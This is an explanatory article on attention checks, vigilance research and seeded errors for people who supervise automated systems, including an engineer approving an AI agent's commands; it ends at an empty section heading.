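# Engineered Attention Checks for People Who Supervise Autonomous Systems

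## What attention checks are and why supervisors need them

An attention check is any device or procedure designed to test, record or sustain the attention of someone who supervises a machine. Railways, car makers and airports use them. The need for them grew as automation moved people from doing a job to watching a machine do it. In 1970 the engineer Thomas Sheridan described this change as a shift from active to supervisory control. The supervisor's remaining work is to notice the occasional fault and step in. People are poor at this, and they can get worse at it when the machine is more reliable.

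Suppose an engineer asks an AI agent, a program that carries out long tasks with little help, to clean up a company's file storage. Before each command that changes a file, the agent asks for permission with a yes-or-no prompt. The engineer reads the first few prompts carefully, and the commands are all sound. By the hundredth prompt, the engineer presses "yes" before reading to the end of the line. If that command deletes live records instead of old copies, it still runs.

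The scene is invented, but *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes in general terms how repeated approval requests wear down scrutiny until review becomes a reflex. This can happen unnoticed, long before anything breaks. It matters because many AI agent systems depend on people to check their work. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 such systems in real use, 74 percent of which relied primarily on human evaluation.

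### Why supervisors miss things

The engineer's case involves three problems that psychologists have studied, and the oldest concerns time. During the Second World War, British radar observers flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay, watching for blips from German submarines. Though trained and motivated, they missed more signals as the watch went on. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in a National Academies book on workload, describes how the Royal Air Force asked for an explanation and the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied the problem in the laboratory.

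*Mackworth's clock is still ticking* (Shalev, 2022) describes Mackworth's "clock test" in detail. A participant watched a six-inch pointer move around a plain white surface, one step each second, and had to report when it occasionally jumped two steps. Shalev gives the rate as 12 jumps in 20 minutes, while Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat The Mackworth Clock* gives about 12 per half-hour. At either rate, jumps made up at most 1 percent of the movements. Sessions lasted one hour, two hours, or two half-hours with a half-hour rest in between. Two other groups had something else to attend to during a two-hour watch. One group waited for instructions by telephone and received a single message after an hour, encouraging them to try harder. The other also watched a board on which an aircraft supposedly entered a danger zone after an hour, and the experimenters told them to expect more signals then.

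Detection fell by about 10 percent after the first half-hour and then declined more slowly. A rest after the first half-hour restored it fully. The telephone message produced a sharp rise, although waiting for the call had lowered performance overall. The danger zone made no difference. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, adds that feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline, but that urging people to be more attentive had no effect. The ring of the telephone therefore probably mattered more than the encouragement. But Mackworth's participants heard it only once, so the result doesn't show whether repeated calls would have had the same effect.

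The vigilance decrement is the decline in people's detection of rare events as their time on watch increases. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, the decline is usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, with at least half of it in the first 15. It does not always occur. Adams and colleagues found little or no decline when people monitored between 6 and 36 sources at once for several hours, but their participants missed signals throughout, so a steady detection rate can still be a poor one. Idleness alone does not explain the decrement, since Grier (2003) notes that people rate vigilance tasks as mentally demanding as well as tedious. In *The Sustained Attention Paradox*, Sharpe (2025) argues that "perfect vigilance", defined as absolute, uninterrupted awareness, is impossible for human beings. Under that definition the claim is easy to accept, but it does not establish how much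 better than Mackworth's participants a supervisor could be.

The prevalence effect is the tendency to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. It does not depend on fatigue, so it can affect a reviewer who has just started. In a mock baggage-screening task that *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites, cutting the share of trials with a target from 50 percent to 1 percent quadrupled the miss rate.

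Supervisors can also become complacent, meaning that they check an automated system less closely than its actual record of faults warrants. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments and found that complacency arises when people have several tasks and the manual ones compete with the automation for their attention. An engineer who approves commands while answering email is in this position. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026) warns that software that takes over more decisions when network defenders are busy can train them to rubber-stamp the rest.

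Some of this trust is reasonable. After ninety-nine sound commands, it makes sense to spend less time checking the next one, and a supervisor who redid all the machine's work would defeat the purpose of having it. But better automation worsens all three problems, because it makes faults rarer, lengthens the quiet stretches between them, and gives the supervisor good reason to look elsewhere.

### Hits, false alarms and what lies behind them

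Judging whether a check helps requires scoring the reviewer. The hit rate is the share of real faults that the reviewer catches. It misleads on its own because, as the ILO Encyclopaedia's *Vigilance* (2011) points out, anyone can catch 100 percent of faults by flagging everything. The false alarm rate, the share of sound items that the reviewer wrongly flags, would also be 100 percent.

Signal detection theory uses the two rates to separate two qualities of the reviewer. It treats each item as giving the reviewer some amount of evidence that something is wrong. Faulty items give more on average, but the two groups overlap. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the averages of the two groups: how well the person can tell faults from sound items. The criterion, written c, is how much evidence the person demands before flagging one. In the simplest version of the theory both groups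 follow bell curves of equal width, and the formulas are

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

where z turns a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. A higher c means a stricter reviewer, who flags less. The numbers below are invented.

| Reviewer | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) |
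|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh | 70% | 7% | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Stricter about what to flag | 50% | 2.3% | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Less able to tell faults from sound items | 50% | 16% | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Fresh, but looks away half the time | 35% | 3.5% | 1.4 | 1.1 |

The two reviewers in the middle rows both catch half of the faults, but for different reasons, and only their false alarm rates show the difference. Looking away halves the last reviewer's hit and false alarm rates, so the formulas give a lower sensitivity and a stricter criterion even though the reviewer's skill and standard have not changed. Jerison and Pickett raised this possibility in 1963, when they suggested studying people's decisions about whether to look at the display.

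Researchers still disagree about which of these changes produces the vigilance decrement. Swets, one of the developers of the theory, concluded in 1977 that a stricter criterion usually accounted for most of it. See and colleagues pooled 138 experimental conditions in 1995 and found that sensitivity fell in the great majority. *The vigilance decrement* casts doubt on the 1995 result, partly because many of the studies had so few false alarms. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, explain that if false alarms start near zero, they have no room to fall, and a stricter criterion then looks the same as a loss of sensitivity. The dispute matters in practice because a warning sound may bring back someone who has looked away, but it will not help a reviewer who reads every line and cannot recognise the bad one.

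### Four families of check

Presence checks are the oldest kind and require only a simple response. A nineteenth-century night watchman carried a clock on his rounds and marked it at each station with a key fixed there. In the morning his employer could see that he had walked the route, but not whether he had looked at anything. The dead man's handle on a train cuts the power and applies the brakes when the driver lets go. Some modern cars similarly require the driver to nudge the steering wheel every so often while the car steers itself. Permission prompts differ because they give a person a real decision to make, but a single key press satisfies them too.

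Driver monitoring and other methods that sense the person don't require a deliberate response. A camera near the steering wheel tracks the driver's eyes and head, and software issues an attention reminder, perhaps a light and then a sound, if the driver looks away for too long. However, a driver can look at the road without paying attention to it. In eye-tracking studies, people searching for rare targets sometimes look straight at a target and still miss it.

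Vigilance probes are small extra tasks whose speed or accuracy indicates alertness. In 1958 Jenkins had people watch a Mackworth clock and press a button whenever a light flashed. As an unbroken watch went on, they missed more jumps of the clock and responded more slowly to the light. On average, they caught the most jumps and made the fewest false reports when they responded quickly to the light. Half-minute interruptions every five minutes greatly reduced both kinds of decline. The psychomotor vigilance task, which Dinges and Powell introduced in 1985, keeps only the reaction-time part. A person responds to a timer for ten minutes or less, and researchers commonly count any response slower than half a second as a lapse. The task detects lack of sleep very well, but it doesn't measure whether a well-rested reviewer is reading the commands on the screen.

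The last family consists of seeded errors and staged failures, which test the supervisor on the job itself. A seeded error is a known fault placed among real items. Threat image projection, for example, is software that inserts a picture of a gun or an explosive into the X-ray image of a real bag and records whether the screener finds it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) similarly proposes planting known errors in AI agents' output and treating each one the user misses as direct evidence of worsening judgement. In a staged failure, someone deliberately makes the automation malfunction, as when an instructor makes the autopilot disconnect in a flight simulator.

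### Measuring attention, raising it, and acting when it lapses

An attention check can measure attention, raise it, or trigger a response when it lapses, though people often speak as if all checks kept supervisors alert. The dead man's handle only triggers a response. It stops the train when the driver lets go, but does nothing if the driver daydreams while gripping it firmly. The psychomotor vigilance task only measures attention, while Mackworth's telephone call raised performance without recording anything.

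Airports use threat image projection for several purposes at once. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes airports using it to train screeners and to monitor them at work, and a screener whose monthly score falls below a set standard must take remedial training. The scores therefore serve for both measurement and response, but even a large store of them does not show whether the planted images make screeners better at finding real weapons. The scores are also a good measure only if screeners treat planted guns as they would real ones.

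Asking people about their attention can also change it. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls and, after a quarter of the searches, asked whether their minds had been on the task. The researchers suspect that the question brought people's attention back to the task, so their figures understate how much minds wander when nobody asks. An employer might welcome that effect, but its records would then describe attention under frequent checks and be of little use for judging attention on a shift without them.

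Some proposals rest on the untested assumption that a check will raise attention. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* recommends keeping operators calibrated by periodically sending a sample of automatically handled cases back to them. The idea is plausible, but the paper offers it as part of a design and reports no test of its effect on operators.

### Habituation and gaming

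Habituation and gaming can make a check that once worked ineffective. Habituation is the weakening of a person's response to a repeated check until they answer it without thought. The engineer at the hundredth prompt has habituated without deciding to. Gaming is satisfying a check without giving it the attention it is meant to secure, and it usually takes some ingenuity.

In an early case, the psychologist Brian Shackel took Mackworth's clock test in 1952 on consecutive nights without sleep, and his score did not fall. Nobody had asked him how he did it, and he explained only years later, in *How I broke the Mackworth clock test (and what I learned)* (2009). As Gizmodo retells it, Shackel had paced the room and counted the clicks. When the pointer was one space ahead of his count, he knew it had jumped and pressed the button. The test allowed 15 seconds for a response, so most of his late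 presses scored as hits. He found counting hard, but easier than sitting and staring. The experimenters wanted to know how long a sleepless person can keep watching a display, but Shackel, who produced their most striking result, detected the jumps while mostly not watching it.

A log of button presses looks the same whether the person is alert, responding out of habit or gaming the check, but habituation and gaming need different remedies. Varying the timing or form of a check may slow habituation. To counter gaming, the designer has to make the check hard to pass without doing the work, which is the main reason to use seeded errors instead of buttons.

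### What different kinds of evidence can show

No single kind of study can settle whether checks work. Theory can predict whether a planted fault should make a reviewer better at detecting faults or only more inclined to flag things, but the prediction can be wrong. Laboratory experiments test such predictions well because the experimenter knows where every target is and can assign people to conditions at random. However, their participants search for letters for an hour or so and face no consequences for missing one. Experiments in which the automation fails are closer to the supervisor's real task, including the moment of taking over, but people in a simulator may be expecting a failure.

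Road studies can follow drivers in their own cars long enough to show habituation, but serious crashes are too rare for most of these studies to count, so researchers often rely on glances and warnings. Airports have records of very large numbers of planted images but few real bombs to compare them with. Field trials in offices and online work can show how planted tests affect paid workers over weeks or months, including whether the workers learn to spot the tests. Accident reports describe failures that no experimenter would have thought to stage, but they can't give a failure rate because investigators don't write reports about the days when a check worked. Studies of people reviewing AI agents are the most relevant to the engineer at the hundredth prompt, but researchers have only begun to do them.

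## Theory: how planted faults could raise detection of real ones

Planting known faults among real work makes faulty items more common in what the reviewer sees. Signal detection theory predicts that the reviewer's criterion for flagging a fault should loosen, while sensitivity stays the same.

### The best criterion when faults are rare

In the earlier example of the engineer who approves an AI agent's commands, suppose that each command arouses some level of suspicion, x. Sound commands average 0 and faulty ones average d′, and each group follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The engineer must choose a cut-off, k, and flag any command for which x is above it.

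Landy, in *Signal Detection Theory*, derives the best cut-off from Bayes' rule. An impression of strength x is exp(d′x − d′²/2) times as likely to come from a faulty command as from a sound one. Multiplying that figure by the odds of a fault before reading, p/(1 − p), where p is the share of faulty commands, gives the odds after reading. If a missed fault and a false alarm cost the same, the engineer should flag whenever those odds exceed 1. Taking logarithms and solving for x gives

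k = d′/2 + ln((1 − p)/p)/d′

The first term is the midpoint between the two averages, which is the best cut-off when half of the commands are faulty. The second term raises the cut-off as faults become rarer. (The criterion c defined earlier is the same cut-off measured from the midpoint, so k = c + d′/2.)

Suppose that d′ is 2 and that 2 percent of commands are faulty. The cut-off k that gives the fewest errors overall is then 1 + ln(49)/2, or 2.95, and an engineer who uses it catches only 17 percent of faulty commands. If someone plants enough faults to raise the share to 10 percent, which takes about 89 for every 1,000 real commands, the best cut-off drops to 2.10 and the hit rate rises to 46 percent. The last two columns below show the effect on 1,000 real commands, 20 of them faulty.

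| Share of faulty items the reviewer sees | Cut-off (k) | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Real faults caught, of 20 | Sound commands flagged, of 980 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.95 | 17% | 0.2% | 3 | 2 |
| 5% | 2.47 | 32% | 0.7% | 6 | 7 |
| 10% | 2.10 | 46% | 1.8% | 9 | 18 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 84% | 16% | 17 | 155 |

Because d′ is 2 in every row, the engineer's ability to tell faults from sound commands stays the same, and only the willingness to flag changes. To catch 46 percent of faults while still flagging only 0.2 percent of sound commands, the engineer would need a d′ of about 2.85.

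Raising the fault rate from 2 to 10 percent by seeding leads supervisors to catch about 6 more real faults per 1,000 commands, but also to raise 16 more false alarms. If both kinds of error are equally harmful, seeding makes things worse. It helps only when a missed fault does more harm than about 2.8 false alarms, as a missed deletion of live records easily would.

Landy's full formula has a further term for cases where one kind of error is worse than the other, and a reviewer who treated a miss as 5.4 times as bad as a false alarm would use the same cut-off as one who saw a fault rate of 10 percent. But laboratory evidence gives little reason to expect that an employer could get the same effect just by telling reviewers that misses are serious. Reece (1973), in *Factors Affecting Performance Decrement in Vigilance Tasks*, describes an experiment by Williges in which the share of signals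 significantly affected the cut-off but payoffs did not. Guralnick made hits worth ten times as many points as correct rejections, with a $25 bonus for the top scorer, and performance barely changed. Reece suspects that the bonus was too remote to motivate most people. Levine did find an effect of payoffs, but had not told participants how common signals were.

People respond to how often faults occur. *The vigilance decrement* describes a 1969 experiment in which Baddeley and Colquhoun showed people a row of six disks every two seconds and asked them to report when one was a little larger. The share of rows with a larger disk ranged from 2 to 36 percent, and hits and false alarms both rose with it. In *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, participants found 40 percent of targets when one trial in ten had a target and 58 percent when half did. False alarms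 rose from 0.4 to 2 percent. Those averages imply a d′ of about 2.4 when targets were rare and 2.3 when they were common, so sensitivity barely changed, while c fell by about 0.5. The formula predicts a fall of about 0.9, so people adjusted in the right direction but by too little.

One set of results fits the theory less well. In the four experiments in *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search*, people missed a larger share of targets when targets were rare, as expected, but a higher target rate did not lead to more false alarms. Sessions averaged only one to six false alarms, which may have hidden a small effect, but the researchers doubt that this fully explains the result. Something besides the criterion probably changes when targets are rare.

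### Four mechanisms

**Expectancy** concerns how reviewers estimate p. Deese proposed in 1955 that people on watch keep averaging the intervals between signals and use the result to predict the next one. Baker added that someone who misses a signal concludes that signals are rarer than they are, and so misses more. In the worked example, an engineer using the best cut-off for a 2 percent fault rate flags only 0.5 percent of commands. If the engineer took 0.5 percent as the true fault rate and reset the cut-off to match, the hit rate would fall from 17 to 5 percent, and another round would take it below 1 percent. Real reviewers' hit rates do not collapse like this, and Reece cites evidence against the strict version of the argument. Under that version, people should become readier to report signals when signals make up more than half of events, but Simpson found in 1967 that they became stricter.

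If detection depends on expectancy, the timing of seeds matters a great deal. In a 1963 experiment that Reece also describes, McGrath and Harabedian varied the gaps between signals from 9 to 300 seconds. Detection improved as a gap went on when all gap lengths were equally common, but got worse when nearly half the gaps were under a minute. A reviewer would therefore learn when to relax if seeds were evenly spaced, but not if they were placed by an independent random draw for each item. Telling reviewers about the seeds they missed should also help, because it corrects their estimate of the fault rate. Without that feedback, seeding only slows the circle, since a reviewer who sees 10 percent faults still flags only about 6 percent of items. Once seeding stops, the benefit should fade as the reviewer relearns the true rate. Colquhoun and Baddeley found this kind of carry-over when people who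 had practised with 18 percent signals caught more in a later session than people who had practised with 2 percent.

**Arousal** theory, which grew out of work by Hebb in the 1950s, holds that monotony lowers alertness and that varied stimulation keeps it up. It explains why a short rest restores detection, which expectancy cannot, because a rest gives the watcher no new information about how common signals are. On this view, a planted fault helps by breaking the monotony, so it need not resemble a real fault or come with feedback. McGrath found that even irrelevant background sounds improved performance on a visual watch. The gain from planted faults should appear at once, weaken as the reviewer gets used to them, and disappear soon after they stop. But more stimulation is not always better. Bakan and Manley found that people did better at a listening task when blindfolded. Reece notes that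 researchers have seldom found bodily measures of arousal that track performance on watch, which makes the theory hard to test.

Arousal and a looser criterion change hits and false alarms in different proportions. If seeds restore the attention of an engineer who was looking away half the time, hits and false alarms both double. In the worked example, where only the criterion moves, hits rise less than threefold and false alarms rise elevenfold. Both effects may be needed, because Inman, Sato and colleagues (2023) found in a preregistered replication, *Bias and Lapses Control Vigilance Decrement but Not Sensitivity, Again*, that criterion shifts and lapses of attention accounted for most of the vigilance decrement. Dewis and colleagues propose that people miss rare targets mainly because their minds wander more often when there is little to find.

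Only **feedback and learning** could improve perception itself. Nobody may discover for months that a reviewer approved a bad command, but the correct answer to every seed is already recorded, so the system can reveal a miss within seconds. A reviewer who sees what they overlooked may learn to recognise it, which would raise d′. This should take days, work only with feedback, and outlast the seeding, though only for the kinds of fault that the seeds included. Whether practice improves sensitivity on watch is unsettled. Colquhoun and Edwards found that d′ rose over eight days in three tasks, but several other researchers found no change between sessions. Reece suggests that learning appears when the task is hard to begin with.

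**Deterrence** relies on reviewers expecting to be caught if they skim. *Psychology of Oversight*, a web guide, recommends random audits with consequences, along with known-bad items and uncertainty about when tests occur. Careful reading is worthwhile when the expected penalty for skimming exceeds the effort saved. The expected penalty is the chance that an item is a seed, times the extra chance of missing it by skimming, times the penalty for a miss. If one command in 100 is a seed and skimming adds 50 percentage points to the chance of missing it, the penalty for a miss has to outweigh the effort saved by skimming 200 commands.

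Deterrence should begin when seeding is announced, before the first seed arrives, and last until reviewers learn that the seeding has stopped. Seeds have to arrive at unpredictable times, and feedback matters mainly because it keeps the threat believable. The argument assumes that reviewers weigh up what they are doing, but the engineer who presses "yes" out of habit does not. Deterrence is also easy to get around if the employer penalises only missed seeds, because a reviewer's safest course is then to flag nearly everything.

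### When the gain carries over to real faults

A reviewer who gets better at catching seeds has not necessarily got better at catching anything else. The formula for the cut-off shows what the criterion shift depends on, once each fault counts in proportion to what it costs the reviewer to miss it:

k = d′/2 + ln(S / (R + w × u × N))/d′

Here S is the number of sound items, R is the number of real faults, and N is the number of seeds of the kind in question. Of those seeds, u is the share that the reviewer cannot tell from real faults, and w is how much missing a seed matters relative to missing a real fault. In the worked example, S is 980, R is 20, N is 89, and u and w are both 1, so the fraction is 9 and k is 2.10. If N, u or w is zero, the seeds have no effect and k returns to 2.95.

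Planted faults are most misleading when reviewers can recognise them, because the detection records then look better as the benefit shrinks. A reviewer who recognises a planted fault flags it and judges the remaining items by how often faults occur among them.

| Share of seeds the reviewer recognises | Hit rate on seeds | Hit rate on real faults |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 46% |
| Half | 68% | 36% |
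| Nine in ten | 92% | 22% |
| All | 100% | 17% |

An employer who saw only the scores on seeds would think the reviewer in the last row was perfect, even though seeding had not improved that reviewer's detection of real faults. The calculation covers only the criterion, and recognisable seeds might still help through arousal. In Reece's second experiment, one of the laboratory tests of artificial signals, the artificial signals steadied people's criterion even though people could tell them from real ones if they looked closely.

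The seeds also have to cover the same types of fault as the real ones. Planted deletion commands give the engineer no reason to expect more leaked passwords. They may even draw attention away from leaked passwords, since *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that people looking for several targets favour each in proportion to how often it appears. *Understanding the contribution of target repetition and target expectation* (Godwin, Menneer and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes, as its title indicates, two reasons why common targets are easier to find. People expect them, and people have seen the same ones before. Any gain from repetition would be limited to faults that look like the seeds.

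Planted faults that are too easy to find could teach reviewers to stop looking too soon. In *Quitting thresholds in visual search are impacted by target present detection times*, the experimenters controlled how quickly people found targets by adding them to the display partway through a search. When targets appeared after two seconds, people gave up on displays with no target more than three seconds sooner than in a control experiment, a drop of 25 percent. They also inspected fewer items than when targets appeared after four seconds. An obvious planted error in the first line of a command might therefore make an engineer less likely to read to the last line.

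Finally, missing a seed must have a consequence, the w in the formula. A reviewer who knows that a missed seed has no consequence can reasonably ignore the possibility that an item is planted. The consequence could be as mild as a message and a second look at the item. The payoff experiments suggest that small stakes do little, but *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that reward reduced the tendency to miss rare targets.

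### Why presence checks lack this route

A request to nudge the steering wheel or press a button can raise detection only through arousal. It may bring back a supervisor who has drifted off, but only to the level of detection that person already had, and the effect fades as the supervisor gets used to the prompts. Such a request doesn't increase the number of faults a supervisor meets, so it gives no reason to flag more readily. It can't teach anyone what a fault looks like, because it has no right answer that bears on the work. It also doesn't deter skimming, because a person can pass it without reading anything.

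Permission prompts can reduce detection further. If an agent asks about another 1,000 commands, all harmless, the share of commands that are faulty falls from 2 to 1 percent. The best cut-off for flagging a command then rises, and the hit rate at d′ = 2 drops from 17 to 10 percent.

### Human oversight of AI as signal detection

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply the same theory to people who check AI output. They argue that oversight reduces risk only if the overseer reliably detects errors, and that features of the task, the system and the person may affect either sensitivity or the criterion. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, add that detection also depends on whether the errors are detectable and whether the available interventions work. Their most demanding standard also requires the overseer to leave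 sound output alone, which is a reason to count the false alarms that seeding causes.

An AI system can shift a person's criterion even when no faults are planted. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) found that when a system recommends an answer, the recommendation changes how much evidence a person considers sufficient. With hypothesis-driven systems, people kept roughly the same criterion they used without AI. The engineer's agent makes recommendations, since it proposes each command for the engineer to accept, so planted faults would have to counteract the resulting shift.

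Langer and colleagues extend the account from inaccurate outputs to unfair ones, where someone must choose a standard of fairness before anyone can score hits and false alarms. This is also a problem for planted faults, because a planted calculation error has a known answer, but two reviewers could disagree about a planted unfair decision and each be right by their own standard. Gaube and colleagues also point out that some unfairness shows only across many decisions. To test whether reviewers notice it, the employer would have to plant a whole pattern rather than a single case.

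## Laboratory experiments with artificial signals

Around 1959 psychologists began adding known signals to long monitoring tasks to see whether people would then catch more of the real ones. They called the additions artificial signals, and Garvey, Taylor and Newlin were among the first to try them.

Wilkinson's 1964 experiment, which Reece describes, included most of the important comparisons. People listened to tones against white noise for an hour a day over five days and had to tell 0.5-second tones from 0.37-second tones. Everyone did three sessions without artificial signals and two under one other condition. Three groups heard 40 artificial signals identical to the real ones, with full, partial or no feedback on their responses. Another group received full feedback but heard 40 artificial signals that differed from the real ones, each lasting 0.66 seconds.

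Artificial signals identical to the real ones improved detection of real signals, and people did better with feedback than without it. The distinct 0.66-second tones helped even more. False alarms also rose, so at least part of the gain came from a greater willingness to report a signal. Expectancy theory predicts the benefit of identical signals, since they make signals seem more common to the listener. It explains the benefit of the distinct tones less well, because those tones give the listener little information about how often the real signal occurs.

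Other early results were mixed. Budin found that a few artificial signals steadied performance but a large number made the decline worse. Baker and O'Hanlon (1968) gave people a 90-minute brightness task with a second, identical display beside the main one. The second display came on once every half-hour for some people, while others could switch it on themselves. Overall detection did not differ between the groups. Some groups were better at catching the first signal after the second display came on, but for them two signals always followed within 14 events, so the display may have served as a cue to look. The method was still in dispute in 1975, when Murrell published a critical reappraisal of it.

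### Lights, tones and officers at Fort Bliss

The most direct laboratory test of simple prompts comes from a United States Army programme. *Vigilance Performance as a Function of Task and Environmental Variables* (Bergum and Lehr, 1963) describes 14 experiments on about 600 National Guard trainees at Fort Bliss, Texas. Trainees sat in soundproof booths, usually alone, and watched a ring of 20 red lamps light up one after another. They pressed a button when a lamp failed to light. In most of the later experiments, a lamp failed to light 12 times an hour, or about once in every 1,200 flashes, so signals were much rarer than in most laboratory work.

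In the tenth experiment, 80 trainees watched for failed lamps for 135 minutes. Two groups also had to press the button whenever a separate green light came on, 6 or 12 times an hour. A third group had to press it to silence a loud tone 6 times an hour, and a fourth group had no extra signals. Neither the lights nor the tones improved detection of failed lamps. The groups with extra signals did slightly worse than the fourth group, but not significantly, and detection declined over the session.

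Bergum and Lehr call the lights and tones "false signals", but a trainee could answer them without examining the ring of lamps, so they are closer to presence checks or vigilance probes than to seeded errors. With 20 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a small benefit, although the same programme found benefits from other measures with groups of that size.

| Measure | Effect on detection of failed lamps |
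|---|---|
| Green light to answer, 6 or 12 times an hour | No significant effect |
| Loud tone to silence, 6 times an hour | No significant effect |
| Feedback on half or all of the real signals | Slightly better, but not significantly |
| 20 cents for each signal caught, minus 20 cents for each miss | Better for the first 20 minutes only, and worse than the unpaid group in a later session without pay |
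| Ten-minute rest after each half-hour | Significantly better |
| About four visits from a superior in 135 minutes | Significantly better |

The visits are harder to interpret than the rest breaks. A lieutenant colonel or a master sergeant entered the booth, stayed until at least one lamp had failed, and pointed out any failure that the trainee missed. The trainee therefore had company, feedback and a superior's scrutiny at once. A visit was also a clue that a lamp was about to fail, and at least 4 of the session's 27 signals would have come during visits. Even so, scrutiny may help by itself. Becker and colleagues cite an experiment by Miyazaki in which filming people as they searched improved their detection overall, although they still missed a larger share of targets when targets were rare.

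### Artificial signals that resemble real ones

Reece's second experiment used artificial signals that people could notice only by doing the real task. Thirty students, in three groups of ten, looked into a viewing mask for an hour while white lines appeared one at a time for 0.3 seconds each. Nearly all the lines were 3 centimetres long. The students had to press a button when a line was 3.1 centimetres long, or 3.2 for the few who could not see the smaller difference. About 320 lines appeared every quarter of an hour, and four of them were signals.

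One group saw four real signals in every quarter-hour. For a second group, Reece raised the number to seven in the third quarter-hour and ten in the last. A third group saw four real signals in every quarter-hour, plus three artificial lines in the third quarter-hour and five in the last. The artificial lines were 2 millimetres longer than the real signals, and the students were not supposed to respond to them.

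Detection fell significantly in the constant-rate group, but not in the other two. Sensitivity stayed roughly level in all three groups. The criterion became stricter over the hour in the constant-rate group, but stopped getting stricter after the second quarter-hour in the others. Students rarely pressed the button for an artificial line, so a habit of pressing more often cannot explain the result.

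The evidence is weak, though. Each group's score for a quarter-hour is based on as few as 40 real signals, four for each of ten students. Reece also tested the change within each group separately, and a significant fall in one group and a non-significant fall in another do not show that the groups differed.

Another experiment compared artificial signals that were identical to the real ones with artificial signals that were distinctly different. Eighty-two university students did a two-hour monitoring task in which real signals made up 2 percent of events. Artificial signals made up another 8 percent, raising the total to 10 percent, as in the worked example of the engineer approving commands. A machine could give immediate feedback on the artificial signals. The identical signals significantly raised detection of real signals, while the distinct ones produced no comparable gain. Feedback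 significantly affected the number of false alarms.

These results conflict with Wilkinson's, in which distinct signals did best. One possible explanation is that an artificial signal helps when people have to examine the real display closely to notice it. Wilkinson's longer tones and Reece's longer lines required this, but the green light and the loud tone at Fort Bliss did not. This is a guess based on experiments that differed in many other ways.

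A higher rate of signals does not necessarily stop the vigilance decrement. In *Target Probability, Response Demands, and the Vigilance Decrement*, Skinner, Ruacho and colleagues (2025) showed 56 people a stream of images, most lasting 0.8 seconds, and asked them to respond to those lasting 1.2 seconds. Each person did the task with these targets making up 10, 15 and 20 percent of the images. People responded more often and had higher sensitivity when targets were more common, but their detection still declined over time. The decline might have disappeared in Reece's experiment because Reece increased the rate during the session instead of holding it constant.

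### The sonar experiments

The strongest evidence from watchkeeping research comes from sonar. Sonar operators look for weak or brief signs of a target, which rarely appear, and usually get no feedback on how well they are doing. *Countering loss of vigilance in sonar watchstanding* (Mackie, Wylie and Smith, 1994) reports four experiments in which the researchers injected artificial targets into the task, gave participants feedback on their performance, and measured how long participants took to detect targets.

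Detection times fell in all four experiments. The reductions were statistically significant and large enough to matter in operation, and they generally grew as the watch went on, when a vigilance decrement would do the most harm. A fifth experiment confirmed the benefit with trained sonar operators using prototype displays for an advanced sonar system.

People may report a target sooner because they see better or because they are willing to report it on weaker evidence. Mackie and colleagues therefore analysed the results with a model based on signal detection theory, and found that people had both lowered their threshold for reporting a target and become more efficient at detecting one. People given injected signals and feedback also spent significantly more time looking at the search display.

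That extra looking may account for some of the gain in efficiency, since looking away lowers measured sensitivity even when skill is unchanged. Whether the gain comes from looking more or from greater skill hardly matters to an employer, because the operator finds more either way. But the role of extra looking suggests that the gain would be smaller for someone who was already examining every item.

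False alarms rose modestly, which the researchers judged tolerable given how much sooner people found targets. People quickly recognised most of their false alarms and reported the mistakes. This trade-off would look worse in a job where a false alarm is hard to reverse.

Feedback probably contributed, but its effect is hard to isolate because the treatment combined it with the injected signals. The researchers did show that having more signals to detect did not fully explain the benefit. The experiments also covered only individual watches, so they did not test whether operators would respond the same way after months of injected targets.

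### Bursts of frequent targets

Research on the prevalence effect also took up the same idea. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had run the mock baggage search in which making targets rare raised the miss rate from 7 to 30 percent, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. In 2007 they reported an attempt to reverse the effect, which *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes in detail.

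Participants searched simulated X-rays of luggage for weapons. They trained on 300 images, half of which contained a weapon. They then searched 1,000 images without feedback, and only 2 percent of these contained a weapon. Among these images, the researchers inserted ten bursts of 40 images in which half contained a weapon and participants received feedback on every image.

The bursts removed the prevalence effect, so participants no longer missed a larger share of the rare targets than of the frequent ones. But participants also raised more false alarms, and their sensitivity stayed about the same. They caught more real targets because they had become more willing to report one. The method also increased the workload by adding 400 images to every 1,000 real ones.

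Two later studies tested bursts on professionals, one with cytologists, who examine cell samples for signs of cervical cancer, and one with airport baggage screeners. In both, the bursts raised sensitivity and loosened the criterion, which stayed looser during the rare-target images that followed. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* suggests that bursts can restore sensitivity only where rarity has lowered it, as it had in these two tasks but not in the original one.

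The effect of a burst wears off within a few dozen images. This is hard to reconcile with the 2007 result, because the bursts there were separated by stretches averaging 100 images in which targets were rare, so the effect should have been absent for much of each stretch. However, each participant saw only about 20 rare targets, too few to show whether misses increased towards the end of a stretch.

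Wolfe and colleagues also tested whether any frequent target would help people find a rare one. When people searched for tools of any kind, they found a rare tool more often if another tool appeared frequently. But a water bottle that appeared in 44 percent of images did not help people find a gun that appeared in 1 percent.

### Scattering the known targets

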